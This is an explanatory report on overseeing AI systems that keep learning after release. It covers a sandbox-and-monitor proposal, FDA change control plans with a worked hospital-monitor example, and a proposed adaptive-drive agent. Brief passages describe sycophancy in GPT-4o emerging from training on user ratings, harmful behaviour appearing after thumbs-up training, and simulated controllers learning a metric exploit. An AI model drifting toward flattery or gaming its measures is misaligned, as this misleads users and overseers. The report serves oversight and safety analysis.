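Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system at any moment by its behavioural profile, a list of measurements of what it can do and what it tends to do. As the system learns, this profile traces out a path, or trajectory. An ordinary safety test measures only the starting point. Their approach has two parts:

- Before release, evaluators put the system in a sandbox, a controlled environment where it interacts with simulated users for a long time and keeps learning. At intervals they pause the learning and measure the profile. Some of the simulated users try to corrupt the system.
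- After release, a monitor trained on the sandbox data predicts how the profile of each deployed system will change and how uncertain that prediction is. Developers could then intervene before the system becomes dangerous.

For GPT-4o, such a sandbox would have tested how the model would behave after many rounds of training on users' ratings, as well as its current behavior.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every system after every update when general-purpose systems learn separately from each user. Composer is easier to test because all its users share the same weights.

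They acknowledge two obstacles that could defeat their approach. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting. If a difference between two copies of an agent doubles with each session, a gap of 0.001 grows to about 1 after ten sessions. Developers might avoid this with update rules that shrink such differences.

The second obstacle is that a system may settle into any of several stable patterns, depending on its early experiences. For example, a coding agent might save a note that its user likes quick fixes, read the note before the next task, make another quick fix, and save another note. An agent that started with a more careful user could settle into careful habits in the same way. If 1% of agents end up in a harmful pattern, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent sandbox runs will all miss it, and a 5% chance that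 300 will. Among a million deployed agents, 10,000 would have the problem. These figures assume that the sandbox matches real use.

A single sandbox run can show that a system has either problem, but no number of runs can prove that it has neither, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also recommend protections like filters on what the system writes and circuit breakers that pause or reverse its learning. A circuit breaker on Composer's edit rate could have stopped the drift towards questions if someone had been measuring edits, but OpenAI had no comparable measure for sycophancy.

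A realistic sandbox also needs realistic users, and Cursor turned to live training because users are hard to simulate. Developers would face the same difficulty if they tried to predict the effects of live training in advance. Rough simulations can still reveal some faults. When Williams and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A similar trial might have shown OpenAI the risk of its new reward signal, provided the simulated users liked flattery as much as real users do.

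## Approving updates in advance: the FDA's change control plans

Cursor and OpenAI wrote their own release tests and decided for themselves whether to release an update. Medical device makers in the United States have less freedom, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI devices before they go on sale and generally has to review significant changes too. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes a system that evaluates a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely the same afterwards. A maker that retrained its model every few months could need a new review each time.

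Since December 2022, US law has let device makers describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without asking again.

### The statute and the three parts of a plan

Congress provided for these plans in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, meaning its general medical purpose. The FDA may set performance requirements and require the maker to give notice if the device stops working as intended under the plan.

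Another provision limits gradual change across generations of devices. Many makers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a plan, they must compare the new one with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a version changed under the plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

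The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August 2025. Like the FDA's December 2024 version of the same guidance, it asks for a plan with three parts. The 2024 version describes them in detail:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device will get the same update. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
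- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the acceptance criteria, which the maker sets in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

A plan can cover continuous learning, in which software updates the model without human involvement. The FDA considers such plans more complex and suggests that makers limit what automatic updates can do.

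Most of the guidance consists of recommendations, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker departs from it, the FDA can seek to have the device seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

The FDA had authorised 1,250 AI-enabled devices by some point in 2025, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*. That total includes devices without change control plans, so it doesn't show how widely makers use the plans.

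### One update to a hospital monitor

The 2024 guidance gives the example of a hypothetical intensive-care monitor. Its model reads signals such as blood pressure and heart activity, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. To pass, the new model must significantly reduce the false-alarm rate, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original model's.

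The FDA leaves the figures blank and does not say what triggers this update. Elsewhere, it suggests retraining when enough new data has arrived, when the data has drifted, or at regular intervals. The maker has to keep the test data away from the people and software that develop the model, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.

Suppose the original model detects 90% of unstable patients and the margin is 3 percentage points. The new model detects 89% of the n unstable patients in the test. If the maker treats the original 90% as exact, the lower end of the new model's 95% confidence interval is about

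0.89 − 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11/n)

This has to be above 0.87. With 400 patients it is 0.859, so the update fails, but with 1,600 it is 0.875 and the update passes this part of the test. The required evidence therefore depends on the size of the test as well as the margin. The FDA asks makers to explain in advance how they will choose the sample size.

If the model fails, the maker has to record the failure and not release the update. It can repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Without a rule like this, a maker could keep testing a poor model until it passed by luck.

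The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original device and the previous version. With a 3-point margin, a series of updates that each lose 2 points of sensitivity would fail the comparison with the original at the second update, when the total loss reaches 4 points.

After a successful test, the maker releases the update, revises the labelling and tells users how performance has changed. It then monitors the device for harm and loss of performance. The FDA asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for restoring an earlier version, but its example does not include a rollback.

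### Changes that need a new submission

The guidance describes several other hypothetical devices. In each case, the authorised plan covers the change in the middle column but not the one on the right.

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital monitor | Fewer false alarms at nearly the same sensitivity | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Use on more smartphones with suitable cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
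| Ventilator software | Better settings for a subgroup of patients | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube software | Detecting more misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

The plan lets the maker change the model within stated limits, but giving the model a new purpose requires outside review. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission, so the maker can't lower a target in order to release an update that missed it.

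A plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA generally expects it to also preserve the device's indications for use, which specify the conditions and patients the device is for. The FDA might allow a plan to add a compatible device or component to the indications, but it thinks most larger changes would be hard to judge in advance.

### When the threshold or the right answer goes out of date

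The FDA reviews a plan before the drift it is meant to handle occurs. Medical Device Network reports the agency's view that tests on past data or fixed benchmarks can establish a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. The FDA has also asked for ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*.

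An acceptance threshold can lose its meaning even if the model performs as before. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of unstable patients and gives a false alarm for 5% of stable ones. The hospital then starts admitting less seriously ill patients to the unit.

| Unstable patients per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
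| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are the same in both rows, so the monitor still meets its thresholds. But most alarms are now false, and nurses may start to ignore them. This is virtual drift, since only the mix of patients has changed. A plan could catch the problem by also requiring a minimum share of alarms to be correct.

Real drift is harder to handle. The monitor's alarm is supposed to show that a patient needs prompt clinical action. Suppose a new treatment works only if doctors start it earlier, so 25 patients with milder signs now need prompt action as well as the original 100. The monitor's stated purpose hasn't changed, but it now covers more patients. If the monitor detects 90 of the original 100 but only 5 of the other 25, its sensitivity is 95 out of 125, or 76%. As with the anchor items for language-model judges, a test that reuses the old human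 labels would miss this change. It would still show 90%, because those labels reflect the old standard.

The FDA tries to prevent this by asking makers how they will replace old data so that the data reflects current patients and the current standard of care. But in the ventilator example, using a different reference standard from the one in the protocol requires a new submission. This gives the maker an incentive to keep the old standard, because it may then be able to continue under the plan without another review. Under the plan, outside reviewers learn of a change in the right answers only if somebody notices the change and acts on it.

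A successful alarm can also corrupt the data for the next update. Suppose doctors respond to 100 correct alarms and prevent 60 patients from getting worse. If the maker labels those 60 alarms as false because nothing bad happened afterwards, retraining will train the monitor not to sound for similar patients. Its false-alarm rate in the test would then improve because it no longer flagged patients who needed help. To avoid this, the maker would need to label what patients needed when the alarm sounded, as well as what happened to them later.

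### A similar boundary in *Artificial Id*

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, September 2026) draws the line between fixed and adaptable parts differently. It proposes an agent in which a general reasoning model works out how to do things and a separate adaptive drive, the "artificial id", influences what the agent continues to pursue. Hard constraints and the agent's authority to act stay outside the drive, so adaptation can't trade them away. The drive can change what the agent attempts, but authorisation from outside the drive determines which actions go ahead.

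The FDA's plans let a device change how it works while keeping the same purpose. An artificial id could also change what it pursues, as long as it stayed within its constraints. This would be useful for an agent whose designers can't list every task in advance, but the constraints would then have to exclude every harmful pursuit. Reviewers have something more definite to check when a device has a stated purpose.

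Shkolnikov tested only a small part of the proposal, using a simulated organism whose controller has 20 parameters. The controllers had no explicit instruction to find food, but those that kept the organism near food lasted longer and left more slightly varied copies. When Shkolnikov reversed the left and right signals from the food sensor, populations that could no longer adapt spent less than 1% of their time near food. Populations that kept adapting spent more time near food than the best fixed push without sensors, which achieved about 40%.

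In another test, the food moved from one source to another. The adaptive populations then spent between 54% and 80% of their time near food, compared with 17% to 43% for the frozen ones. Whether the controllers took on a new purpose depends on how the original is worded. They changed only their means if the purpose was to stay near food, but they abandoned it if the purpose was to stay near the first source. A regulator that approves a written purpose must also choose how broadly to word it. Broad wording leaves room for adaptation but lets more changes through without review.

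In one simulated environment, the controllers also learned an exploit, a constant backward push that kept the organism just inside the feeding area. A hand-built controller that used the sensors did better. Measuring time spent near food would have shown an improvement, but not how the controllers achieved it. Shkolnikov did not test the combined agent or the boundary around it.

### What a general-purpose model would require

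Law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend's Lawfare article *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) explains why continual learning would undermine rules that treat an AI model as a finished product. Some laws apply only to models trained with computing power above a threshold, but a model could gain abilities through use after release that this measure misses. One option he raises is to regulate how developers allow their models to change, which resembles the FDA's use of change control plans, although he doesn't discuss medical devices.

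For a general-purpose model, regulators would need a purpose specific enough to test, because almost any change is consistent with "help the user". They could instead specify many separate uses, but they would have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose there are 200 uses, and an update has an independent 1% chance of making each one unacceptably worse. The chance that at least one gets unacceptably worse is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A rule that blocked an update whenever this happened would block most updates, while an average across all 200 uses could hide a serious decline in one.

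After each update to a general-purpose model, whatever the update was meant to improve, tests would also have to look for dangerous abilities that nobody planned. The monitor's maker needs a new submission to claim that the device predicts instability, but users of a general-purpose model can discover a new ability that the developer never advertised. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a model that becomes able to conduct a cyberattack.

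If each user's copy learns separately, there could be at least as many models as users. The FDA allows plans for changes at individual hospitals, provided the maker explains which local conditions justify them. With millions of copies, a developer would have to monitor each one or show that none could move beyond an approved range. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuously monitoring individuals' models could threaten their privacy. Responsibility for a change could also be unclear. In his example, an insurance agent unintentionally teaches a model to discriminate, but the model's developer knows far more about how to prevent this.

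The FDA is already considering a more limited version of these problems. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The discussion paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

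*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps makers get devices through FDA review, describes the proposed tests in more detail. Some would check clinical knowledge, while others would check whether a device stays within its intended scope during a long conversation or under pressure from a user. Refusing too often would also count as a failure. Where a question has no single correct answer, the device's answer could be compared with those of a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician. After a change, the maker could test the same capabilities again, and independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations.

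These tests would apply to the finished medical product, not to the general-purpose model inside it. That makes the purpose easier to define, but another company may control the underlying model and change it without involving the device maker. The FDA asks how to handle such changes. A device maker could keep using one version of the model or repeat the tests before accepting a new one, but only if the model's developer gives notice and keeps the old version available.
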